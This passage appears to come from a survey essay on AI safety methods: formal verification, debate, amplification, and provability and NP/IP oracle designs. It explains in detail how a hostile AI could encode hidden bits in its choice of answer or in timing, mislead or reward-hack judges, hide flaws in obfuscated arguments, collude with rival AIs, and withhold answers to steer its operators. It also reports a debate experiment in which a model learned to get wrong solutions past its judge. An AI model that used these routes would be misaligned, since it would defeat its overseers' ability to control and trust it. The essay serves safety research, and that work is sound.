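Ammann largely concedes this. Natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it, so the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Yet Ammann intends it for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can exploit human psychology. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and how much economically valuable work would remain if people used such an AI only on tasks that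 avoid this problem.

One way to avoid it is to leave the AI almost no choice about what people see. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. For example, 83 and 97 are the only two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8051. An AI asked for these factors, smaller one first, can only give them or decline, so it can send its operators at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could carry 10 bits, enough for a very short hidden message. Most engineering problems have far more acceptable answers than that. For these, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry, which reduces the danger without requiring a theory of the human mind.

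### Programs, protocols and narrow machines

In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (October 2025), Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, writes that a system can fail because its code doesn't match the specification or because the specification doesn't match the world. A proof rules out only the first kind of failure. Dougherty therefore treats proofs as one layer of defence among several, and admits that earlier position papers caused problems by suggesting otherwise. Proofs about code also normally leave out side channels that an attacker can use, such as the time a chip takes or the power it draws. According to Dougherty, Omohundro would still rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than rely on layers.

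Dougherty also agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that proving things about a large neural network's weights is hopeless for now. In one 2024 attempt on toy networks, the computation needed for a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width required nearly eight times as much computation.

The objection therefore rules out guarantees about open-ended physical and social effects, such as a promise that a molecule will harm nobody or that a report will mislead nobody. Proofs about programs and protocols are still possible, because people designed those systems and can write down their rules in full. But the claim has to be about the program itself, for example that it never writes outside its own memory. Proving that its messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server would require a model of every server it might contact.

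It is harder to say whether the objection applies to narrow machines. Goldhaber and Omohundro propose designing a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. A lock makes a good test because it has few parts and involves no biology. In 2024 Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody would manage it. At those odds, Hatfield-Dodds needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning to break even. Hatfield-Dodds wins if by the end of 2026 there is no formally verified design of this kind with at least three working copies. If there is one, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. People discussing the terms soon raised the question of what counts as picking. A proof might cover every tool that locksmiths use today but miss a device somebody builds next year.

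In 2026 ARIA, which backed the gatekeeper programme, shifted the main focus of its applications work from physical systems to cybersecurity. This fits the sceptics' view, but it isn't a clear concession. When ARIA (2025) announced earlier that it was dropping a planned machine-learning team, Dalrymple said this was because AI companies would soon produce the necessary capabilities anyway. The programme page also still refers to verifying "cyber-physical systems", meaning machines controlled by software.

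ARIA now asks teams for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. One project it funds, Keystone, concerns the software that runs language models for many customers at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a flaw in this software could let an attacker shut down a service that businesses and governments depend on, or break the separation between customers who share a chip.

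Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software of this kind but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. The talk's first reason is that machine learning will keep outperforming hand-written rules at some tasks, so people will go on using systems that nobody can verify. The second is that a tool that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent, because a user can ask it for the best next action, carry that out and ask again. A proof that the serving software isolates customers from one another would still hold if a customer did this, but it wouldn't limit what the resulting agent did to the rest of the world.

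## The case for debate and amplification when no formal statement exists

A city with two designs for a new transit system might ask an AI which is better. A proof checker can't help, because nobody can define "better" in a formal language. Somebody has to weigh what each design costs, which neighbourhoods it serves and how much disruption people will put up with. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) use this example in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and observe that for most useful tasks no program can score the result.

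People can score some of these tasks. Someone who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one. But nobody can reliably tell from a report which transit system will work better, and it might take ten years to find out. If people reward an AI for reports they like, it may learn to be convincing whether or not it is right. Debate and amplification, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, keep people as the judges but use AI to break a hard question into pieces they can judge. Both are mainly ways to train an AI, using these judgements as the training signal.

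### Questioning a prover

The theory behind debate comes from interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader can check but can't ask its author questions about. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust, and makes some choices at random.

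The sum-check protocol shows why questions help. For example, the formula f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2, where each variable is 0 or 1, gives 0, 1, 1 and 3 on its four possible inputs, so the sum is 5. The verifier must confirm this sum without adding up all the values. The prover and verifier both work modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 5 and sends the expression 3x + 1. For any value x of the first variable, this should equal f with the second variable at 0 plus f with the second variable at 1.
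2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 4, and confirms that they add up to 5.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96 for the first variable, say 10. The prover's expression gives 31, so the prover now has to defend 31.
4. The prover sends 11x + 10, which is f with the first variable fixed at 10. At 0 and 1 this gives 10 and 21, which add up to 31.
5. The verifier picks a random number for the second variable, say 20, and works out f directly. It gets 230, or 36 modulo 97. The prover's last expression gives the same, so the verifier accepts.

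Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. It can't send 3x + 1, because the verifier would get 5 in step 2. It has to send a different line, such as 4x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and this holds modulo 97 because 97 is prime. These two meet only at x = 0, so the prover escapes in this round only if the verifier picks 0, which has a 1 in 97 chance.

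If the verifier picks 10 instead, the prover has to defend 41 when the true value is 31. To do that, it must send another wrong line, which again has at most a 1 in 97 chance of passing when the verifier computes f itself. Over both rounds, the lie has at most a 2 in 97 chance of succeeding. A larger prime can make that chance as small as anyone likes.

With four inputs, the verifier saves no work. With 50 variables and a short formula of the same kind, there would be more than a quadrillion inputs to check, but the verifier would need only 50 rounds and one calculation of f. The random numbers must be unpredictable, since a prover who knew the next number would be 0 could cheat every time. The verifier's logic must also be correct, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalizes the protocol in Isabelle.

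### NP and PSPACE

Computer scientists describe the reach of such methods with complexity classes, which group questions by the resources needed to answer them. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. "Does this number have a factor below a million?" is in NP because the factor is a certificate.

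PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, because a computer can try every possible certificate in turn and reuse the same memory. It also includes questions with no obvious short certificate, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Most experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

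A single certificate covers the problems in NP. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE, which is why some people have proposed building question-answering AIs, or oracles, on them. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes Shamir's result.

Shamir's result doesn't carry over to questions that depend on human judgement. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain that it fails when the verifier can consult a black box, which gives answers but whose workings nobody can write down. The sum-check example suggests why. The verifier caught the lie by calculating f at 10 and 20, although the original question was only about 0 and 1. A person can say whether a contract clause is fair, but there is no formula for fairness that the verifier could calculate at other values. Brown-Cohen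 and colleagues address this by having two provers compete.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a competition between two AIs, which can be copies of one model. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so during training each AI gets better at finding flaws in the other's statements. The method depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

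Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One AI answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the fast passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't see every argument for and against each place, but if each AI uses its best objection and that objection fails, the weaker ones would probably have failed too.

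The same method can settle questions with an enormous number of parts. For example, an AI claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must also say how many are in each half. The true counts are 15 up to 50 and 10 above 50, so if its figures add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Its opponent picks a wrong figure, and the AI must split that range the same way. After at most seven splits, the AI is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that 91 is 7 times 13. For the primes up to a trillion, 40 splits would be enough.

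Irving and colleagues prove that debate of this kind can answer any question in PSPACE with a judge who needs only polynomial time. But the proof assumes an idealized game in which both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake on the small question at the end. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know the correct count for every range, which could take far more computing power than any real AI has. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with people.

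The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could identify 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels. When two programs took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit it had named beforehand, the judge picked the right digit for 88.9% of the images. But the programs could not lie about the pixels, whereas debaters using ordinary language can lie in any sentence.

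Debate differs from a proof checker mainly in that a person has to read the AI's explanations, which gives the AI a chance to manipulate them. Irving and colleagues hope that short statements leave too little room for manipulation, and that the other AI will expose any attempt. They also worry that judges will stick to what they already believed, and admit that a successful lie could be disastrous.

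The protection also disappears if the two AIs cooperate. Some interactive proofs use two provers, and the verifier checks their answers against each other, as police do with two suspects. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes how powerful this is in theory, but the check fails if the provers can coordinate their answers. Debate relies on the rivalry between the AIs to prevent this. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AIs when both seem honest, but rejected this because the two could then tell consistent lies. Even with opposed rewards, an AI that puts some other goal ahead of winning could keep quiet about its opponent's lie. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would accept one AI's answer without human judgement if the other raises no objection, so silence would be enough to let a harmful answer through.

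### Amplification

Amplification needs no opponent. It starts with a person, H, and an AI model, X, that knows almost nothing. Christiano and colleagues train X in a repeating cycle:

1. H receives a question and breaks it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of X answer the smaller questions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns to give that combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.

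At first the copies of X give useless answers, so H can answer only easy questions, and X learns to answer those. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns from these too. If this continues, X should come to approximate what a very large team of copies of H could work out together. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.

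For the transit system, H might ask one copy to compare the designs' costs, another their usefulness and a third their risks. The cost question can be split again into construction, maintenance and disruption. H then decides how much each consideration matters, so X learns H's values along with the facts. The split can be inefficient as long as H and the copies together do better than one copy alone, because X can then learn from a system better than itself.

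Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial problems. In one of them, X has to find where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. The question for 40 repetitions can be split into two: where the item is after 20, and where an item in that position ends up after 20 more. X learned all five kinds of problem nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

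In these tests a short program split the problems, so they show that the training works but not whether people can split real problems usefully, which is still unknown. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists which tasks can be usefully split as an open question, and warns that the parts can lose context from the whole question.

Errors can also accumulate. Suppose ten rounds of splitting each question in two produce 1,024 small questions, and each answer has a 99% chance of being right. If the final result depends on every answer and nothing catches the mistakes, the chance that all the answers are right is about 1 in 30,000. A formal proof can have millions of steps because the kernel checks each one, but here people or the model that imitates them must do some of the checking.

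In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same class of problems, PSPACE, whose problems can be posed either as a long contest between two players or as a deep tree of smaller questions. Irving and colleagues think debate has a practical advantage when there are many options. For example, if one debater proposes a holiday in Alaska, the other can name a better destination, whereas amplification has to work through the destinations in groups.

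### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate has a more serious weakness than biased judges, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. They report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can find the mistake.

A debate about the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, shows how a dishonest debater can win. A quick test shows that the number is composite, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a practical time. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. The dishonest debater splits whichever range the honest one challenges, and this repeats until the debate ends at a small range that almost certainly contains no factor. The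 judge finds nothing wrong with that range and rules for the dishonest debater.

If the judge distrusts any argument that leads to such a dispute, a dishonest debater could attack an honest argument the same way, by saying that one of its thousand steps must be wrong without being able to say which. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one side thinks is probably sound and the other thinks probably isn't.

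Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA-2048 example itself to defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. Their experiments, in which people debated physics questions, worried them more. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, and nothing obvious distinguished these arguments from honest ones. To build one, the liar chooses a supporting claim that would be true if the lie were true and otherwise has about an even chance of being true, then defends it with another such claim, and so on. After enough of these, some are bound to be false, but neither debater knows which.

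Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is like NP except that the checker may also make random choices. This limit removes most of debate's theoretical advantage over a single certificate.

Obfuscation does not work against a proof checker, because the checker reads every step and nobody has to know in advance where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano note that a debate could do the same with enough computing power to check every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI's own reasoning is quite short, a version in which people could judge every step may be too long for the AI to produce.

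### Two ways to repair debate

In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 method from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI still has to write out the full argument. Another looks for a bad step, and a person judges only the disputed step. The honest side needs at most a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so a thousand-page contract would need no more than a ten-page one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized one of their main theorems in Lean. The method works only when the AI can set out its reasoning in steps that careful people could check in full, given enough time.

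In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid writing everything out. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. The prover scores only if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error.

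Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible factors of a composite number into five ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, but neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each claim an 80% chance of being true. If the prover picks a range at random and says the estimate is "too low", the claim is true four times in five, and the prover gains 20 points, the difference between 80% and 100%. The claim is false one time in five, and the prover loses 80 points. The prover's average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer helps the prover, and the estimator doesn't have to find the factor.

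Some honest arguments also lose. The honest prover needs a stable argument, in which small errors in the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ·ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

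A single bad step usually ruins a formal proof, so prover-estimator debate offers little for the long chains of reasoning that a proof checker handles easily. It is best suited to questions with many independent pieces of evidence, where a proof checker has nothing to check.

Each claim must also be split into only a few smaller claims, because the estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims. That factor is about 33,000 for five claims and a billion for ten. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error that came from the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

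### Experiments with human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about subjects few of them knew well, such as mirror life, and then to choose again after reading a debate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The share of right answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, people did no better than before.

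This is evidence for debate, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People started below 50% partly because the experiment was designed so that about half of them began with a false belief about the subject. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

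These debaters had not been trained to win, but those in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, were. A model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the judge worked alone, the stronger model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. The stronger model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When a second copy of the model criticized each solution before the judge decided, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%.

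The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, the judge favoured long answers, so the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which also left less room for good ones. A sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof regardless of its length.

Weaker judges might do better if the AIs worked together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs settle their differences step by step and present a joint conclusion. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. But collaboration removes much of the rivalry that is supposed to expose lies, so it is a poor choice for AIs that might collude.

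None of these experiments involved an AI far more capable than its judges and determined to deceive them. The available evidence on larger gaps in ability is discouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of contest between an AI and its overseer. Debate did best for a given gap, but all four worked less well as the AI grew stronger. An average improvement is useful for training but offers much less protection against a hostile generator, which may need to get only one harmful output accepted.

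### Between a proof and an opinion

Some researchers combine a strict procedure with a more flexible AI, as in the self-proving model, which has to convince a fixed verifier of each answer. A model trained on the sum-check example would answer 5, send 3x + 1 and respond to the random number it got back. Users don't have to trust the training, but somebody still has to write the verifier as an exact procedure, so a formal statement is still needed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the classical guarantees assume a verifier that performs every check perfectly, which a person reviewing an AI's answer won't do.

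*Theoria*, by Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), accepts informal reasoning but makes it easier to check. One AI solves a problem, and another rewrites the solution as a series of steps, each of which changes a running list of what has been established. Each change needs a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem to justify it. Separate AI judges check whether the justification covers everything that changed. A calculation may turn 2x + 3 = 7 into x = 2, but it may not divide by a quantity that could be zero unless an earlier step has ruled that out. If any step fails and the system can't repair it, the system does not certify the answer.

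Saldivar and Slivinski ran Theoria on 185 expert-level problems, most of them in mathematics. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4%. The AI that solved the problems was right on 83.8% of all 185, so the error rate among certified answers was roughly half as high, but the other 80 problems were left without a certified answer. Four AI judges reviewed the nine mismatches, agreed that Theoria was wrong in only one case, and found most of the others ambiguous.

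However, Theoria was no more accurate than a simple procedure. Saldivar and Slivinski asked two AI models to read each solution and rate their confidence in it. Of the 105 answers each model rated highest, 92.4% and 93.3% were right. Theoria did better than a single AI reader on 95 solutions with a planted error, catching 90 where the reader caught 79. Nearly all of the difference came from hidden assumptions, as one would expect from a format that requires every assumption to be stated. Theoria caught 29 of the 32 hidden assumptions and the single reader caught 20. They did equally well on arithmetic mistakes.

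Theoria also leaves a written record that people can dispute step by step. But its judges are language models, and an AI trained against them might learn to fool them, as Google DeepMind's model did. If the first step misstates the problem, for instance by replacing "at most" with "at least", the answer can be wrong even if every later step is correct. Formal proofs have the same problem when the specification is wrong. Another system, *VeryTrace* (2026), is a little closer to formal proof because a program reruns the calculations, so no AI has to judge those steps.

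The table compares formal proof with debate and amplification in their basic forms.

| | Formal proof | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people must state formally** | The specification and, for claims about the physical world, a world model | Nothing about the question itself | Nothing, but someone must be able to split the question into useful parts |
| **What people trust** | The checker, specification, world model and the rest of the trusted base | The judge, and the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie | Whoever splits the questions and combines the answers, and the AI copies that answer the parts |
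| **How it fails under pressure** | The generator exploits a bug in the checker, or a gap in the specification or world model | A debater exploits the judge's biases, or hides a flaw where neither side can find it | Wrong answers to small questions add up to a wrong answer to the large one |
| **Whether it needs rival AIs that do not collude** | No | Yes | No, but copies of one AI may share the same errors or aims |

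## The objection that checked answers are safe but of little use

People who judge a debate have to read what the AIs write, which gives a clever AI many chances to mislead them. The opposite extreme is to let people see almost nothing of an AI's output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explores this approach in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue between characters named Alice and Bob.

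Alice thinks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would be safe, and she revises the design each time Bob finds a flaw. She first puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with only a radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the AI could still manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits, enough to say which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob replies that a hostile AI would name the policy that helps some future hostile AI.

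In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A verifier checks the proof and outputs a single bit, 1 for valid or 0 for anything else. Thermite then destroys what is left. Bob agrees that this might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless". Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world.

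Alice answers that the box could put mathematics two hundred years ahead. Bob doesn't dispute this, but says MIRI's researchers have almost never been in a position where they knew exactly which theorem they wanted and lacked only the proof. He says most of their work is coming up with the theorems, so having the box all along would have put their field perhaps a month ahead.

So Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems too, such as one about a framework for building AI. Bob finds this much more dangerous. When people fix the theorem, the AI controls only one bit. If it picks from a million theorems, its choice carries about 20 bits, and people will read the theorem and act on it. Bob fears that the framework would contain some trick that lets the AI take over later. Even if the proof is valid, the framework could have a flaw that the theorem doesn't cover.

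### What counts as saving the world

Bob is applying a demanding standard. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI expected that once one developer could build an AI capable of destroying the world, several more would be able to within a couple of years. A safe AI in one laboratory doesn't help if the others are still free to build a dangerous one, so they look for a pivotal act, an action large enough to end that danger. The reference page on the term at LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. A card that stops all further dealing could be pivotal, but one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not be, though it would be very welcome.

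The page gives the provability oracle as its first example of something that falls short. Better mathematics might help people make AI safe, but it is one contribution among many. The definition is strict because researchers can argue that almost any project is "relevant" to preventing catastrophe, and will be tempted to do so for projects they already want to work on.

This is a judgement about the oracle's known uses, and the page says that MIRI would make the oracle a high priority if somebody found a decisive use for it. Yudkowsky said much the same in a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022) quotes him as saying that a pivotal act using only an AI that proves theorems would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research, though nobody would yet know how to build even that AI safely.

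Others reject the standard itself. *Pivotal act intentions* argues that AI developers are mistaken to plan on forcibly shutting down all their competitors, and that such a plan harms the institutions that adopt it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that it would be better for the world to become safe through the work of many people and institutions. On that view, Bob's complaint about one more contribution to a big pool is much weaker, because the problem gets solved by many contributions together.

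### Whether people can check a pivotal plan

Yudkowsky made a broader claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that superhuman AI will kill everyone. He wrote that there is no "pivotal output of an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that people could check and then safely use to save the world. To show how powerful a pivotal act must be, he gives the example of destroying every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on, though he denies that anyone should do it.

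The argument is that if people already knew how to prevent others from building a hostile superintelligence, they could do it now. A pivotal plan from an AI must therefore rely on something the AI knows about the world that people don't, so people can't work out everything the plan would do. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know.

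This objection is persuasive for plans that act on the physical world, where a proof is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. It is much less so for mathematics and software. Anyone can check the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, and the result doesn't depend on knowing all the laws of physics. A proof checker can also verify arguments far too long for a person to follow, so "humanly checkable" is a narrower category than "checkable". To rule out checked software as well, Yudkowsky needs Bob's separate claim that nothing of this kind would be pivotal.

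### Getting an answer out without giving the AI a choice

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) replies to "AGI Ruin". It extends Alice's box from theorems to every question in NP. The AI passes a certificate to the checker, which reports "yes" and discards the certificate. The post calls this an NP-oracle.

A reader of the post objected that such a box would be nearly useless, because it might confirm that a design for some nanomachine exists without revealing the design. But if the operators read the certificate, the AI can choose whichever valid one best suits its purposes. Paul Christiano had warned in 2010 that a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also contain an encoded threat.

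The post's solution is to ask for the one certificate that meets a given condition, such as being the shortest, and first alphabetically if there is a tie. The operators then work out that certificate from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions.

Suppose a tank has four drains, which remove 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of water a minute, and its operators want to remove exactly 5. They write a setting as four bits, one for each drain in that order, with 1 for open and 0 for shut. Two settings work, 0110 (2 plus 3) and 1001 (1 plus 4). An AI that was free to send either could use the choice to pass on one bit of its own. The operators instead ask for the first working setting in numerical order:

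1. Does any working setting start with 0? Yes. The AI gives the checker 0110, and the checker adds 2 and 3 and reports only "yes".
2. Does any start with 00? No. This leaves the last two drains, which can remove 0, 3, 4 or 7 units. The setting must therefore start with 01.
3. Does any start with 010? No, because the total would be 2 or 6. The setting must start with 011.
4. Does any start with 0110? Yes.

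The operators now have the setting 0110, and the AI had no influence over which one they got. With 100 drains there would be more than 10^30 settings, but 100 questions would still be enough. If the operators don't know the length of the shortest certificate, they ask about that first.

The difficulty is in the two "no" answers. With four drains the checker can try every remaining setting, but for large problems of this kind nobody knows of a short certificate that no setting works. When an NP-oracle returns no solution, the operators can't tell whether none exists or the AI withheld one. If they took silence for "no", an AI that preferred 1001 could stay silent at the first question. The operators would conclude that the setting starts with 1, and a few questions later they would arrive at 1001.

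The post therefore proposes a stronger version, the IP-oracle, in which the checker asks the AI randomly chosen questions, as in the sum-check protocol. An interactive proof can establish that no certificate exists, so the AI has to prove a "no" as well as a "yes". If it proves neither, the operators know that it has failed or refused.

Proving every "no" could take a lot of computation. The post doesn't specify how much more work an interactive proof would take than solving the problem alone, and says it might be too much even for a very advanced AI. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) addresses this kind of question with doubly-efficient proofs from a single AI, which are designed to be practical for both the prover and the verifier.

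### An earlier version that relied on incentives

Christiano had described almost the same extraction in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), but without proofs of "no". Each question would go to a new AI, which the operators would reward if it produced a valid certificate and punish if it didn't. An AI that cared about its own reward above everything else would never hide a certificate it had found.

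Readers replied that the AIs might coordinate without communicating. If each one can predict that the others will reason as it does, they can all hide their certificates until the questions lead to one that contains a harmful message. Each would accept its punishment, hoping that an AI that escaped would make up for it later. Christiano first argued that an AI with suitable goals would gain nothing from this, but later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The IP-oracle avoids this failure because it never treats silence as an answer.

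The 2010 post also describes a shortcut for long answers, since extracting a large program bit by bit could take many millions of questions. The operators add random constraints, each ruling out about half the remaining solutions, until roughly one is left. The AI can then send that solution whole, because nothing else would pass the checker. Christiano estimated that a proof a trillion symbols long would take about 80 questions.

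### What the oracle could be used for

The 2022 post grades its own suggestions by whether the oracle could do them and whether they would be pivotal.

| Use | Possible with the oracle? | Pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding security flaws, breaking codes | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing more capable AI | Probably | No |
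| Designing AI whose workings people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |

The uses in the top row could bring the AI's owner a lot of money and power. They could also make matters worse, because news of them would probably attract more investment in AI.

Nanotechnology is on the list because machines that build things molecule by molecule could, for instance, destroy the world's GPUs. Chemistry follows mathematical laws, so in principle somebody could write down what such a machine must do and have the oracle find a design. The post's author doesn't claim to know how hard this would be. The task would require a world model that covers the machine's surroundings as well as the machine, and sceptics of guaranteed safe AI expect formal methods to fail there.

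To produce understandable AI, the oracle would search a class of programs simple enough for people to follow and return the one that scores best on some training objective. The untrusted AI couldn't plant anything in the result, but the program could still have the faults that any AI may pick up from being selected for a high score. Its safety would therefore depend on whether people could actually understand it.

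For any extracted answer, removing the AI's choice protects people from an answer picked to harm them, but it doesn't help if most acceptable answers are harmful anyway. Christiano raised the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity. Simon Fischer, who develops a related proposal in *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), concedes that it is safe only for goals that most acceptable plans would reach without doing something dangerous, such as letting the AI out of its box. Fischer expects a request for 10^30 paperclips, for example, to end badly however the plan was picked. This is a problem for anyone who wants a pivotal act, because an ordinary successful plan is most likely to be dangerous when the goal is large enough to be pivotal.

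### Withholding answers

An AI in an IP-oracle can't give a false answer, except with a tiny probability, but it can decline to answer. The 2022 post treats this as a potentially fatal problem. Suppose the operators ask for a proof that a cautious design works, and the AI could provide one but stays silent. They give up on that design and ask about a riskier one, and the AI proves that it works. The AI has steered them to the design it wanted while giving only valid proofs.

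One remedy is to stop using an AI that seems to be holding back, which sharply limits what it can convey. An AI that can answer 20 questions but may skip any of them can produce about a million patterns of answers and refusals. If the operators shut it down at the first refusal, it can choose only how many questions to answer before stopping, which leaves 21 possibilities. They can also give the same problems to several AIs and look for suspicious failures. But nobody can say in advance how hard an unsolved problem is, so an honest failure may look like a refusal, and a replacement AI may have the same reasons to hold back.

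*Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (Häggström, 2018) examines a similar design proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord. The oracle can only answer yes or no, and its operators reset it after every answer. The reset erases its memory of earlier questions, so it can't easily carry out a plan over many answers. Resets don't prevent the kind of coordination that defeated Christiano's incentives, because copies can coordinate without memory or messages if they accurately guess what the others will do.

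The other remedy in the 2022 post is for the operators to decide beforehand what they will ask after each possible result, including a failure. They can then examine every path the AI could send them down and drop the plan if any path ends somewhere dangerous. This requires them to already have a complete strategy for a pivotal act, missing only the answers to well-defined questions. Bob's experience at MIRI suggests that researchers rarely have such a strategy.

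### Timing and other leaks

An answer's timing can also carry information. If the box could return its result at any second within ten minutes, an AI that controlled the delay could choose among 600 times, which would let it send about 9 bits beyond the answer itself. This leak is easier to fix than withholding. The operators set a deadline, treat anything later as a failure, and have the box return its result exactly at the deadline even if the AI finished early. Christiano's 2010 scheme already did this, with a deadline of ten minutes.

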